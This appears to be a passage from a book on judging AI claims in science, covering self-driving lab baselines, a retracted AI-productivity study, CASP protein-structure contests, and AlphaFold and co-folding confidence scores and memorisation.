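Self-driving laboratories need a different comparison, because their software chooses experiments. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews the usual measure, the acceleration factor, which is the number of experiments a baseline method needs to reach a target divided by the number the algorithm needs. The baseline is often random choice or an evenly spaced grid of possible recipes.

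Suppose one recipe in 100 is good enough. The chance that *n* random recipes all miss is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to one half at 69 experiments. If the algorithm typically succeeds after 12, its acceleration factor is 69/12, or about 6. With a stricter target that only one recipe in 1,000 meets, random search needs 693 experiments for the same even chance. If the algorithm needs 35, the factor rises to about 20, even though the algorithm and the laboratory are the same.

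In one project in the review, an algorithm that searched for tough mechanical structures was compared with a grid of 600 designs. Its acceleration factor was 18 or 56.25, depending on the target. Each design in the grid was tested three times, and both factors are consistent with counting all 1,800 tests, so some of the advantage may come from the repeats. Adesiji and colleagues also use an enhancement factor, which compares the best results after equal numbers of experiments. For this project it was only about 1.2, so the algorithm's best structure was not much better than the grid's, although the algorithm reached a good one much sooner.

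The review found 111 studies of self-driving laboratories, and only 40 percent of them reported any direct attempt to measure performance against a baseline. The acceleration factors in its table range from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. The review classes seven of the table's 33 entries as physical experiments. Nineteen replay old measurements as if the algorithm were requesting them for the first time, and the other seven use computational models.

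Adesiji and colleagues conclude that self-driving laboratories are on average six times faster than random sampling, which is slightly high. Only 19 of their 33 entries compare an algorithm with random search, and the median for those is 5. The other entries use a grid, a person or another algorithm as the baseline, except for one that measures how much faster random search was than a human. The seven physical comparisons have a higher median, 18, but three of them come from the same research group. Groups whose algorithm barely beat the baseline have less reason to publish the comparison, so the true figure may be lower.

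Running the baseline once is not enough either. In the example with one good recipe in 100, a quarter of random searches succeed within 29 experiments and another quarter need more than about 138. Compared with an algorithm that needs 12, searches of those two lengths would give acceleration factors of 2.4 and 11.5. Replaying old data avoids this problem because a computer can repeat the comparison thousands of times, but the algorithm can then choose only recipes that somebody has already tested.

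Random search is also a weak baseline, since few chemists choose reaction conditions at random. In one of the more informative comparisons in the review, 50 expert chemists and an algorithm each tried to improve a reaction whose results had already been recorded. The chemists' yields were 15 percent higher over the first five experiments. By the fifteenth, the algorithm was ahead on average, and within 50 it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. An algorithm like this seems to be most useful in a long search, and a chemist with time for only five experiments would do better without it.

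A search can also run too long to be a good test of the algorithm. The enhancement factor usually peaks at 10 to 20 experiments per variable in the recipe, then declines as random search catches up. In the pigment example, the robots baked 500 of the 600 possible mixtures, so the order hardly mattered.

### The study of 1,018 scientists

A broader claim is that AI makes whole laboratories more productive. Toner-Rodgers (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, reported that a large, unnamed American company had given 1,018 scientists an AI tool for designing materials. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44 percent more materials, filed 39 percent more patents and produced 17 percent more product prototypes. The output of the top tenth of scientists supposedly rose by 81 percent, while the bottom third gained little.

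The study's stated design was excellent for isolating the tool's effect. The company had supposedly assigned teams at random to three waves, starting in May 2022, so that teams with the tool could be compared with similar teams still waiting for it. But even with random assignment, the comparison is unreliable if the underlying records are not genuine.

In May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" in the preprint. It asked for the preprint to be withdrawn and said the author, a former doctoral student in economics at MIT, had left. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists thanked in the preprint, said nobody should rely on its findings. MIT did not publish details of its review, citing student privacy.

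The doubts began with Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who had no access to the data. He wrote to Acemoglu and Autor in January 2025, according to Dugan and Lahart's Wall Street Journal report, *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* (2025). The tool seemed to him too good for the date it was supposedly introduced. He knew of only two American materials companies with that many scientists, Corning and 3M, and wondered why either would keep such a success secret. Both companies later told the Journal that they had not run the experiment or shared data with Toner-Rodgers.

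Dugan and Lahart write that Toner-Rodgers appears to have invented the entire study. He told other students that he had real data but faked the agreement to use it after the company wanted to pull out. He did not respond to the Journal.

On either account, one phone call to the company would probably have exposed the problem, if the caller found the number without relying on the researcher. In January 2025, Corning filed a complaint about the web address corningresearch.com, and the UN agency that handled the case found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it. Whoever controls such an address can send email that seems to come from Corning. The Journal does not report that he used it to deceive anyone, but a reviewer who relied on contact details he supplied would have no protection against that kind of deception.

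Comparing drafts would also have raised questions. Between April and September 2024, the reported number of teams fell from 421 to 221, and the reported share of idea generation that the tool had taken over fell from "more than three-quarters" to 57 percent. Figures often change for innocent reasons as a study develops, but a researcher with the original records can show why.

MIT economists have since discussed inspecting students' raw data. This would help most if the reviewer obtained the files directly from the company, because a student who fabricated results could also fabricate the data files. Patent filings would have offered a separate check. Applications usually become public after 18 months, so a reviewer who knew the company's name could have looked for at least the early part of a 39 percent rise in filings.

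MIT's statement removes what had looked like the best evidence on whether AI tools help materials scientists, but it does not show that the tools fail to help.

### What each control costs

Chuang and Keiser later argued, in *Adversarial Controls for Scientific Machine Learning* (2018), that learning systems need controls as strict as those in a laboratory, because they readily exploit quirks of an experiment instead of the pattern the researcher cares about. Scrambling the inputs is the easiest control, since it takes only computing time and no new measurements. If the model still scores well on scrambled inputs, the researcher has to explain what it is using. A sharp drop in the score shows that the inputs mattered for that test, though perhaps not for the reason the researcher has in mind.

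Holding out whole families also needs no new measurements, but researchers have to decide what counts as a family, and they should base that choice on how people will use the model. If chemists will ask about new additives, the test should hold out additives, and if they will change the additive and the starting ring together, it should hold out both. For a similar reason, GNoME's builders kept all crystals with the same formula on the same side of the training-test split, and models that predict how drugs bind to proteins need the same care with related proteins. Researchers should also rotate the held-out families and publish every score, because a single score can mislead. In the Princeton data, the model looks excellent if judged only on the third plate and nearly useless if judged only on the second.

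A baseline for a self-driving laboratory requires real experiments, which probably explains why so many projects skip it. A laboratory could run fewer extra experiments by mixing random recipes into the main search. If 7 of 140 random recipes reach the target, about 5 percent of all recipes do, and random search would typically need about 14 attempts. This estimate uses all 140 results, so it depends less on luck than counting the attempts one random search takes to succeed. Spreading the random recipes over the whole campaign also prevents instrument drift from favouring either method. If none of the 140 succeeds, the share of successful recipes is probably below about 2 percent, so random search would typically need more than 30 attempts.

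Traceable raw data is easy to keep if the laboratory plans for it. Instruments and robots can save each measurement with its time, sample and settings, and someone other than the researcher making the claim can keep a copy. Outsiders can then use these records to test explanations that the original team did not consider. Juelsholt could refit the X-ray pattern of MatterGen's tantalum–chromium oxide because the team had made its files public. Elkan, by contrast, had only the reported results and his own knowledge of the industry.

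## Blind prediction contests for protein structure

The Princeton team itself chose which additives to hold back when it tested its model. The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years since 1994, is a stricter test for researchers who predict the shapes of proteins. People other than the predictors choose the proteins, whose structures have not yet been published.

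Blind prediction contests began because of doubts about earlier successes. In the early 1990s, several groups reported rapid progress in predicting a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence, but their methods did much worse in practical use. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, write that some of the successes may have been "postdiction", in which the predictors already knew the structure.

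### What each rule prevents

Laboratories give the organisers the sequences of proteins whose structures they have solved but not yet published, or expect to solve soon. Teams then typically have three weeks to submit predictions, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental structures and discuss the results at a conference.

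Withholding the structures prevents both postdiction and data leakage, since a model's training data can't include a structure that nobody has released. The deadline ensures that teams submit their predictions before the structures become public. For RNA and DNA, whose structures some laboratories can now solve quickly, the organisers planned a shorter deadline in 2026. Every team works from the same list of targets, so nobody can pick only the proteins that suit their method.

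Assessors see group numbers instead of names, which keeps a team's reputation from influencing its scores. CASP (2026) also bars assessors from competing in the parts they assess, and publishes all the predictions and their scores so that teams can't leave out their failures. Assessors may add new scoring methods, but where possible they also use those from the previous round, which makes it harder to choose a flattering method after seeing the results.

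These rules don't guarantee that a target is unfamiliar. The Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of experimental structures, may already contain a close relative of the protein, which a program can use as a template. Assessors therefore sort targets by how useful the archive's structures are as templates.

### Scoring a prediction

The contest's best-known score is GDT_TS, short for "global distance test, total score". A program lays the predicted structure over the experimental one and measures how far the central carbon atom of each residue (an amino acid in the protein chain) is from its position in the experimental structure. GDT_TS is the average of the percentages of residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms.

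Suppose a protein has five residues, and a prediction misplaces them by 0.5, 0.8, 1.5, 3 and 10 ångströms. Two residues are within 1 ångström, three are within 2, and four are within both 4 and 8. The score is the average of the percentages within each cutoff, (40 + 60 + 80 + 80) / 4 = 65.

An older measure, the root-mean-square deviation, squares the errors before averaging them, so the one bad residue dominates the result. The deviation here is 4.7 ångströms, the same as for a prediction that misplaces every residue by 4.7 ångströms. That second prediction has a GDT_TS of only 25.

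As a rough guide, Lupas and colleagues say that a score of 20 means a largely random structure and 50 means the right overall shape. Above 80, more and more of the details are right, and above 95 a prediction is as accurate as a structure built from experimental data.

### AlphaFold 2 in 2020

In the first round of CASP, predictions for proteins without known relatives were essentially random, and overall progress nearly stopped between 2002 and 2016. The later success is more convincing because the test had proved so hard to pass. Adam's growth test, by contrast, accepted 18 of 20 hypotheses, which left open whether it was simply easy to pass.

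At CASP14, the 2020 round, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 achieved a median GDT_TS of 92.4. On the hardest targets it usually scored above 80, while the best predictions from other groups were below 60. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* reports an average of 88 for AlphaFold 2 over 96 targets. The average is lower than the median because a few poor predictions affect it more.

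Many scientists concluded that the problem was solved for single protein chains, although 92.4 is slightly below the score of 95 that Lupas and colleagues associate with experimental accuracy. A prediction with every residue within 2 ångströms, but 30 percent of them off by more than 1 ångström, would score 92.5. Errors of that size can matter a great deal when fitting a drug into a pocket, though they hardly matter when comparing the shapes of distantly related proteins.

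During the assessment, the assessors knew AlphaFold 2 only as group 427. Its scores were so high that one assessor, Nick Grishin, said the group was either "close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow". Lupas's team, which was also assessing, suggested a test using a microbe's membrane receptor. The team had X-ray data from crystals of the receptor but had failed for almost a decade to work out its structure, so nobody could have leaked it.

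### Predictions that solved crystals

The X-ray data from a crystal give the strength of each diffracted beam but not its phase, which is the point the wave has reached in its cycle. Crystallographers need both to calculate a density map, which shows where the electrons are. In a method called molecular replacement, they place a similar structure in the crystal, calculate phases from it and combine these with the measured strengths. If the starting structure is close to the real one, the map shows features missing from the starting structure, and the structure fits the data better as the crystallographer corrects it. If the starting structure is poor, the method usually fails. According to *AlphaFold two years on*, the method typically works well when the starting structure is within 1.5 ångströms of the real one.

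Researchers used AlphaFold 2's prediction to solve the receptor's structure. Lupas and colleagues describe the other groups' predictions as poor starting points, but *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* (McCoy, Sammito and Read, 2022) reports that several of the submitted predictions worked. This result is therefore good evidence that blind predictions had become accurate, but weaker evidence that only AlphaFold 2's had.

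McCoy and colleagues also tried using AlphaFold 2's predictions to solve 34 crystal structures from the contest. They solved 31 completely and two partially. The predictions failed only for a protein that forms a long coil, which the team solved with a short generic helix instead.

In *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction*, Terwilliger, Afonine and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test on 215 structures from outside the contest. These were released in 2021 and 2022, well after AlphaFold 2's training data ended in April 2018. The original experimenters had obtained the phases by a special measurement, which crystallographers typically use when they expect molecular replacement to fail. The team ignored that measurement and started from AlphaFold predictions. Its automated procedure produced at least partly correct maps for 187 of the 215 structures,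 or 87 percent. *AlphaFold two years on* reports that molecular replacement succeeded for 208, but in 21 of those cases the software found a position for the prediction and the resulting map was still wrong.

### Comparing predictions with density maps

Molecular replacement needs only an approximate starting structure, so it can succeed with a prediction that gets many details wrong. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, checked those details by comparing predictions directly with the density maps for 102 of the 215 structures, chosen for the quality of their maps. This is a more independent check than comparing predictions with the published structures, which are people's interpretations of such maps. The team had made its maps using AlphaFold predictions and not the published structures, so any bias in the maps should favour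 AlphaFold.

The predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the maps, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.86 for the published structures. One reason is that a prediction can be nearly right in each region but slightly bent or stretched overall. The predicted distance between two atoms was typically wrong by 0.1 ångströms when they were 4 to 8 ångströms apart, and by 0.7 ångströms when they were about 50 ångströms apart. When the team used software to bend each prediction towards the published structure, the correlation rose only to 0.67, so local errors must explain much of the gap.

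Proteins are flexible, and even two crystals of the same protein differ a little. To measure how much, the team compared 926 pairs of published structures in which the same protein had packed into crystals in two different ways.

| Difference | Prediction and published structure | Two crystals of the same protein |
|---|---|---|
| Median for whole structures | 1.0 Å | 0.6 Å |
| Median for single residues | 0.6 Å* | 0.3 Å |
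| Residues more than 2 Å apart | 10%* | 5% |
| Side chains in clearly different positions | 20% | 6% |
| Side chains that contradict the density map | 7% | 2% |

*This includes only residues that AlphaFold predicted with very high confidence. A side chain is the part of a residue that differs between amino acids.

One in ten of the residues predicted with the highest confidence was thus more than 2 ångströms from its published position. Some of these were probably correct relative to their neighbours but belonged to a section of the protein that had shifted as a whole. Errors were no rarer among the residues that matter most. Of 733 residues that the original articles mentioned by name, usually because of what they do in the protein, 53 (also 7 percent) had side chains that contradicted the map.

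The comparison with pairs of crystals puts AlphaFold at a slight disadvantage, because both crystals in a pair contained the same components, whereas AlphaFold made its predictions without information about any drugs, metals or partner proteins in the crystal. But the sample was favourable to AlphaFold, which assigned very high confidence to 86 percent of the residues in it, compared with 36 percent in human proteins overall. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating the predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses and checking important details by experiment.

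### What CASP16 found

*Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) summarises CASP16, the 2024 round, in which 110 groups submitted over 128,000 predictions. Scores for single proteins had hardly risen since 2022. According to the organisers, this is because most predictions already agree with experiments as closely as experimental uncertainty allows.

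That is probably true of GDT_TS, but the score is too coarse to settle the question. Any residue within 1 ångström gets full marks, so a typical error of 0.6 ångströms scores the same as the 0.3-ångström difference between two crystals. Predictions for large proteins could also still improve. Of the 21 proteins or protein sections whose best prediction scored below 90, 18 came from targets with at least 500 residues.

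**Complexes**, in which several molecules bind together, were harder to predict. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the targets to high accuracy. Antibodies bound to their antigens were especially difficult, and the group that did best on them still scored poorly on three of the eight. When one residue mutates, a residue that touches it often mutates too. Prediction programs rely partly on this pattern, which is missing between an antibody and its antigen because they did not evolve together.

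AlphaFold 3, a 2024 successor to AlphaFold 2, took part as a control in predicting the structures of drug-like molecules bound to proteins, and it beat every competing group. Its median error was just over 1 ångström. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think that a chemist choosing the next compound to make would want an error below 1 ångström, which about half of the predictions achieved. The targets were also fairly easy, and 189 of the 228 complexes in the drug companies' data involved one protein, autotaxin.

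For almost every one of these targets, at least one group made an accurate prediction, but a chemist without the answer would not know which group to believe. Even if 30 groups each had only an independent 10 percent chance of being right, at least one would be right 96 percent of the time.

Teams also tried to predict how strongly each molecule binds. The best ranking had a Kendall's τ of 0.42, so it put about 71 percent of pairs of molecules in the right order, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The organisers then gave the teams the experimental structures and asked them to try again. The rankings did not improve, so errors in the predicted structures were probably not the main obstacle.

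The results for RNA were worst. Almost all predictions were poor when the archive held no related structure, and deep learning did no better than older methods. For one RNA molecule, the best prediction reproduced nearly all of the ordinary base pairs but none of the six unusual ones that help determine its shape. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main cause is a shortage of training data, since the PDB released just 116 RNA-only structures in 2024.

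### First results from CASP17

The organisers designed the 2026 round around these weaknesses, with separate categories for antibody and other immune complexes, drug-like molecules, RNA and DNA, and proteins that change shape. Among single proteins, they kept mainly those that are still difficult to predict, such as very large ones and those with few known relatives.

The conference took place in Rome at the end of November. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Mao and Yang (2026) write that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's software runs several prediction programs side by side and selects among their results.

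The supercomputing centre that supplied this information was part of the winning team. It gave rankings but no accuracy scores, so the information doesn't show whether predictions of immune complexes are now reliable. The 2024 contest also ranked RNA predictions.

### A test every week

A contest held every two years on a few hundred targets produces results slowly and from a small sample. The Continuous Automated Model Evaluation (CAMEO) has run a faster blind test since 2012. *Beyond Single Chains* (Robin, Škrinjar and colleagues, 2025) describes how it uses the PDB's publishing schedule. Each Saturday the archive lists the sequences of its new entries, and it releases the structures the following Wednesday. In between, CAMEO sends selected sequences to automatic prediction servers. Over 76 weeks in 2024 and 2025, it selected 12,205 targets from 23,629 new entries.

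In CAMEO, AlphaFold 3 placed only about 40 percent of drug-like molecules within 2 ångströms of their true positions. In CASP16, its median error was just over 1 ångström, so more than half were within 2 ångströms. Both tests were blind, but CASP16 used well-studied drug targets, while CAMEO covered a much wider range. A blind test keeps the exact answer out of a model's training data, but the data may still include very similar complexes. Robin and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3's success depended strongly on how closely a complex resembled its training data.

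CAMEO's short window excludes methods that need human judgement or weeks of computing. CAMEO also doesn't give the servers the number of copies of each protein in a complex. AlphaFold 3 ran with one copy of each, which lowered its scores for complexes of several identical proteins.

### Why this field has such a test

The contest depends on a steady supply of unpublished structures to check predictions against. *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16* reports that 56 laboratories in 15 countries offered 103 structures for that round. The laboratories were solving these structures for their own research, so the contest did not have to pay for them. The structures also arrive within months, soon enough to be useful to the predictors.

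The field also agreed early on a score, GDT_TS, which dates from the third round in 1998 and allows comparisons across decades. Such a score is possible because the protein already exists and its sequence is known, so only its shape has to be predicted.

Decades of deposited structures also helped, by giving the models enough examples to learn from. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, DeepMind's description of AlphaFold 2, says that methods based on evolution had benefited greatly from the archive's growth. RNA structure prediction has been tested in the same contest, with similar scoring, since 2022, but there are far fewer RNA structures to learn from, and the predictions are still poor.

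An equivalent contest for GNoME's crystals would be hard to run. Organisers could withhold newly measured crystals and ask teams to predict their structures, but this set, like GNoME's 736 matches, would leave out failed attempts to make a crystal. For a fair test, laboratories would have to try to make a random sample of the proposed crystals and publish every result.

### Limits of the contest

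The targets are all molecules that researchers could study experimentally. They are usually harder to predict than a random new PDB entry, but they don't represent all proteins. All but two of the CASP14 crystal structures that McCoy and colleagues examined came from viruses, bacteria and other simple organisms. Many human proteins also have long stretches with no fixed shape, and these stretches have no single correct structure to predict.

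The reference structures can contain mistakes too. Cragnolini, Kryshtafovych and Topf (2021), in *Cryo‐EM targets in CASP14*, studied seven targets whose density maps came from electron microscope images of frozen molecules. When they adjusted the best predictions to fit these maps, some regions fitted better than the reference structures did. In CASP16, predictions led an assessor to suggest possible improvements to three experimental structures. But such mistakes probably don't explain most of the disagreements, because Terwilliger and colleagues found that where predictions and published structures differed, the published structures matched the density much better.

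A single structure also doesn't show how a molecule moves. CASP16 included ten targets that switch between distinct shapes. The assessors counted five partial successes, only one of which included an accurate prediction of a previously unknown shape. For a piece of RNA from HIV, the closest prediction was halfway between the two shapes that experimenters had observed. That prediction may be wrong, or it may show a real intermediate shape that nobody has observed.

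Another CASP16 task was to predict the shapes of a flexible link between two parts of a bacterial protein. Teams could submit up to 1,000 shapes and say how often the link adopts each one. The organisers compared the submissions with two kinds of measurement, each an average over all the shapes in the sample. None of the 35 submissions came close to matching both, and those that best fitted one kind did not rank highly on the other.

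## Confidence scores that a structure predictor gives itself

Assessors in the prediction contests could compare each prediction with an experimental structure. People who look up a protein in AlphaFold's public database of more than 200 million predictions usually cannot, so they have to rely on AlphaFold's own estimate of its error. This estimate is good for ordinary folded proteins but much less reliable for drug-like molecules bound to proteins. Protein designers now use similar scores to decide which designs to make.

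### How AlphaFold estimates its own error

AlphaFold 2 gives each residue a score from 0 to 100 called pLDDT, or "predicted local distance difference test". It estimates the residue's lDDT, which can't be calculated without the experimental structure. lDDT measures how well the prediction reproduces the distances between a residue and its neighbours within a set radius, usually 15 ångströms. It is the average of four percentages: the shares of predicted distances that are within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms of the true ones. If a residue has four neighbours and the predicted distances are wrong by 0.3, 0.8, 1.5 and 3 ångströms, the percentages are 25, 50, 75 and 100, and the lDDT is 62.5.

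*Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* describes how AlphaFold learned to estimate this score. During training, DeepMind could calculate the real lDDT of the network's predictions because the true structures were available. A separate part of the network learned to estimate that value from 384 numbers that the network uses internally to describe each residue. For a new protein, it makes the same kind of estimate without a true structure to compare against. pLDDT therefore reflects how accurate AlphaFold tended to be in similar situations during training and is not a physical calculation.

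By convention, a pLDDT of 90 or more counts as very high confidence, 70 to 90 as high, 50 to 70 as low and below 50 as very low. *Fold or flop*, a study of AlphaFold's predictions for whole proteomes, stresses that the score covers only local accuracy. In AlphaFold 2 it also covers only the central carbon atom of each residue, which may help explain why Terwilliger's team found so many misplaced side chains in predictions with very high confidence.

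Because lDDT compares distances between neighbours, it can stay high when two parts of a protein are each correct but wrongly placed relative to each other. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* therefore recommends using pLDDT to judge a single domain (a compact section that folds as a unit). For the arrangement of domains, AlphaFold has a second score, the predicted aligned error. For every pair of residues *i* and *j*, this score estimates how far *j* would be from its true position if the prediction were laid over the true structure so that *i* matched exactly.

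For example, a protein might have two domains joined by a flexible linker. Both could have a pLDDT of 95, with predicted aligned errors of about 2 ångströms within each domain and 25 ångströms between them. A biologist could then trust the predicted shape of each domain but should ignore the predicted angle between them.

### Stated and actual accuracy

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches actual accuracy on average, so residues with a pLDDT of about 80 should have a true lDDT that averages about 80. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* compared the two scores for 2.76 million residues in 10,215 protein chains not used in AlphaFold's training, and found that pLDDT was well calibrated.

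Confidence scores can be well calibrated over a large set of proteins despite serious errors in a small part of it. Each row in this made-up example covers 1,000 residues.

| Stated pLDDT | True lDDT, familiar proteins | True lDDT, unfamiliar proteins | True lDDT, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 96 (950 residues) | 76 (50 residues) | 95 |
| 80 | 82 (900 residues) | 62 (100 residues) | 80 |
| 60 | 64 (800 residues) | 44 (200 residues) | 60 |

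The stated and true scores agree exactly overall, but for unfamiliar proteins the stated score is 16 to 19 points too high, so a biologist who studies only such proteins would be badly misled. Calibration also isn't enough to make a score useful. A program that gave every residue the average score would be calibrated but couldn't help anyone tell good regions from bad ones.

### Disorder, second folds and mutations

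Biologists call a stretch of protein disordered if it has no fixed shape, which differs from the term's meaning in crystal chemistry. AlphaFold 2 usually gives these stretches low scores, as it should, and biologists often treat a low pLDDT as a sign of disorder. But a low score can also mean that the region has a definite shape that AlphaFold failed to predict. The calibration test can't distinguish the two cases, because experimental structures leave out atoms without a fixed position, so there is nothing to compare the prediction with.

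AlphaFold 2 shows disordered stretches as long, loose ribbons that hardly anyone would mistake for a real structure. AlphaFold 3 starts from random atom positions and refines them step by step, which can produce neat helices where the real protein has no structure. Its developers acknowledged this problem when they published the model in 2024, and they reduced it by adding AlphaFold 2's ribbon-like predictions to the training data. The invented parts usually get very low confidence scores, so the score still helps identify them, but someone who looks only at the shape may be fooled.

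The score is harder to interpret for proteins with two folds. Human lymphotactin, an immune signalling protein, switches between two quite different structures. A pLDDT of 95 for one of them could be justified but would not show that the other exists. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) cites earlier work which found that AlphaFold's successes with alternative folds came from structures it had memorised.

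A high pLDDT also doesn't show that a mutated protein would stay folded. AlphaFold relies heavily on related sequences and known structures that it looks up in databases. A protein with a few changed residues still has the same closest relatives, so most of the input stays the same and the prediction may too. AlphaFold can also make the opposite error, as in a study described by Masters and colleagues that searched for small, biologically plausible mutations and found some that drastically changed AlphaFold 2's prediction.

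### Binding sites that should no longer bind

Masters and colleagues tested for this weakness in AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. These four co-folding models predict a protein's structure together with that of a ligand, a smaller molecule that binds to it. Most drugs are ligands, so these predictions matter to drug designers. The test removed the information that supposedly mattered, as did the test that replaced chemical properties in the Princeton yield data with random numbers.

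The main example was CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell. ATP's phosphate groups are negatively charged, and positively charged side chains in the binding site hold them in place. The team found the 11 residues with side chains within 3.5 ångströms of ATP and changed all of them in three ways. Changing them to glycine, which has almost no side chain, removed the grip. Changing them to phenylalanine filled the pocket with bulky rings. In the third version, each residue became one as different from it as possible, according to the Miyata distance,

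*d* = √((Δ*p*/σ_p)² + (Δ*v*/σ_v)²)

where Δ*p* and Δ*v* are the differences in polarity and volume between two amino acids, and σ_p and σ_v are the standard deviations of those differences. Alanine, for instance, became tryptophan. In a separate test, the team left the enzyme alone and replaced ATP's phosphates with one, two or three positively charged groups.

To check its expectations, the team also simulated the motion of the atoms and estimated how often the ligand would stay bound.

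| Change | Bound in simulation | What the four models did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All placed ATP in its binding site |
| Residues changed to glycine | 42% | All kept it there |
| Residues changed to phenylalanine | 0% | Two left it fully inside the pocket, and two shifted it |
| Residues changed to dissimilar ones | 0% | All kept it in the original site |
| Three positive groups in place of phosphates | 0% | Two shifted the ligand partly, and two hardly moved it |

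Some predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. The predictions also showed signs of a sensible response. In the third version, for example, Boltz-1 and Chai-1 stacked part of the ATP against a newly added tryptophan, which would be a favourable contact if ATP could get into the pocket.

The glycine test is much weaker evidence against the models than the phenylalanine and dissimilar-residue tests. Although the models left ATP in a site with no side chains to grip it, ATP also stayed there 42 percent of the time in the simulation, held partly by the protein's backbone. The simulation is only a rough guide, because in it ATP left even the unaltered enzyme 39 percent of the time.

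In a test on glucose, Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to the sugar one at a time, which blocks its hydrogen bonds and makes it bulkier. Chai-1 moved the sugar out of its pocket after the first methyl group, which they describe as the expected response. In their own simulation, however, glucose stayed bound 81 percent of the time with one methyl group and 6 percent with two. Judged by the simulation, Chai-1 seems to have responded too early and the other three models too late.

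The models had CDK2 with ATP in their training data, so they might have memorised it. The team therefore repeated the mutations on MEK1, another enzyme, with an inhibitor in its ATP site. None of the models had trained on this structure. Three of them placed the inhibitor correctly and left it in almost exactly the same place after every mutation. RoseTTAFold All-Atom got even the unmutated version wrong.

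In a larger test, the team applied the three mutations to 285 protein–ligand complexes, using only AlphaFold 3. With each mutation, more than half of the ligands that AlphaFold 3 had originally placed within 2 ångströms of the true position stayed there. High-confidence predictions had the same problem. Among complexes with a confidence score above 80, AlphaFold 3 placed 78 percent of ligands correctly before the changes, and between 42 and 52 percent were still in the original position afterwards.

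Nobody made these altered proteins in a laboratory, and some might not fold at all. The test is also slightly unfair because the models were trained on complexes that did form, and they must place the ligand somewhere, with no output for "does not bind". A low confidence score is the only available warning, so the failure of the scores is more troubling than the predicted positions themselves. The developers do not appear to have replied publicly. The four models date from 2023 and 2024, and later ones may do better.

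### Accuracy on unfamiliar ligands

*On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that AlphaFold 3 put 80.5 percent of ligands within 2 ångströms of the true position on PoseBusters, a standard test of ligand placement, or 93.2 percent when it was told where the binding pocket was. The paper cautions that the test may overlap with the training data. In CAMEO's weekly tests, AlphaFold 3's results depended on how closely a complex resembled its training data.

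Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Have protein-ligand cofolding methods moved beyond memorisation?*, built a benchmark called Runs N' Poses to measure this effect. They collected 2,600 high-resolution complexes released after the models' training data ended, and scored each one by its similarity to the closest match in that data. The score covers both the binding pocket and the ligand's shape and position within it. They tested AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix, a model similar to AlphaFold 3.

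All four models became much less accurate as the complexes became less familiar, and even small differences in how the ligand sat in the pocket lowered accuracy. They generally still got the pocket right, so they mostly erred in placing the ligand. According to a version of the abstract on PREreview, a site where scientists review preprints, the problem was worst for ligands the models had seen in only one pocket. Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that the models largely memorise ligand positions, which limits their use in designing new drugs.

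This is a stronger test than altering the binding sites in one respect, because every complex is real and has a measured structure. But it shows less directly what the models rely on. Unfamiliar complexes might also be harder for other reasons, though ligand size doesn't seem to be one, since accuracy hardly varied with it.

A benchmark's average depends heavily on its mix of complexes. Polaris' *Runs N' Poses* page, which hosts the public test set, lists 2,073 complexes, of which 477 have a similarity above 80 and only 76 below 20. If a model placed only 20 percent of ligands correctly in the least familiar group but 80 percent everywhere else, its overall score would be about 78 percent. A chemist working on a new kind of target could not tell from that average how accurate the model would be on it. On the same scale, the MEK1 complex that Masters and colleagues used scores 46, so it was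 new to the models but far from the least familiar.

Škrinjar and colleagues looked for confidence thresholds that separate good predictions from bad ones. Reviewers on PREreview objected that thresholds tuned to their benchmark may not work elsewhere. The reviewers also pointed out that AlphaFold 3's developers had used structures from late 2021 and 2022 to choose between versions of the model, so some of the benchmark may not have been completely new to the model.

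Morehead and Cheng (2024) reached a similar conclusion with another benchmark, PoseBench. Co-folding models generally beat older methods, but even AlphaFold 3 had difficulty with ligands that bind in a new way. Newer scores on the older tests don't resolve the question. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its general-purpose model GPT-6.2 placed 93 percent of ligands correctly on PoseBusters, compared with 50 percent for DiffDock-L, a specialised program. OpenAI acknowledged that memorisation may have raised some of its benchmark scores, because the test structures were public (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*).

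### Using confidence to choose designs

Protein designers use these scores as a filter. A common goal is a binder, a small protein that attaches to a chosen target. One program generates a shape that should fit against the target, and another fills in an amino acid sequence that should fold into that shape. A structure predictor then predicts from the sequences how the two proteins will fit together. The designers keep the designs for which it predicts the intended fit with high confidence, and a laboratory makes them and tests whether they bind. Early projects had to screen 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find binders, whereas recent ones find them among tens or hundreds.

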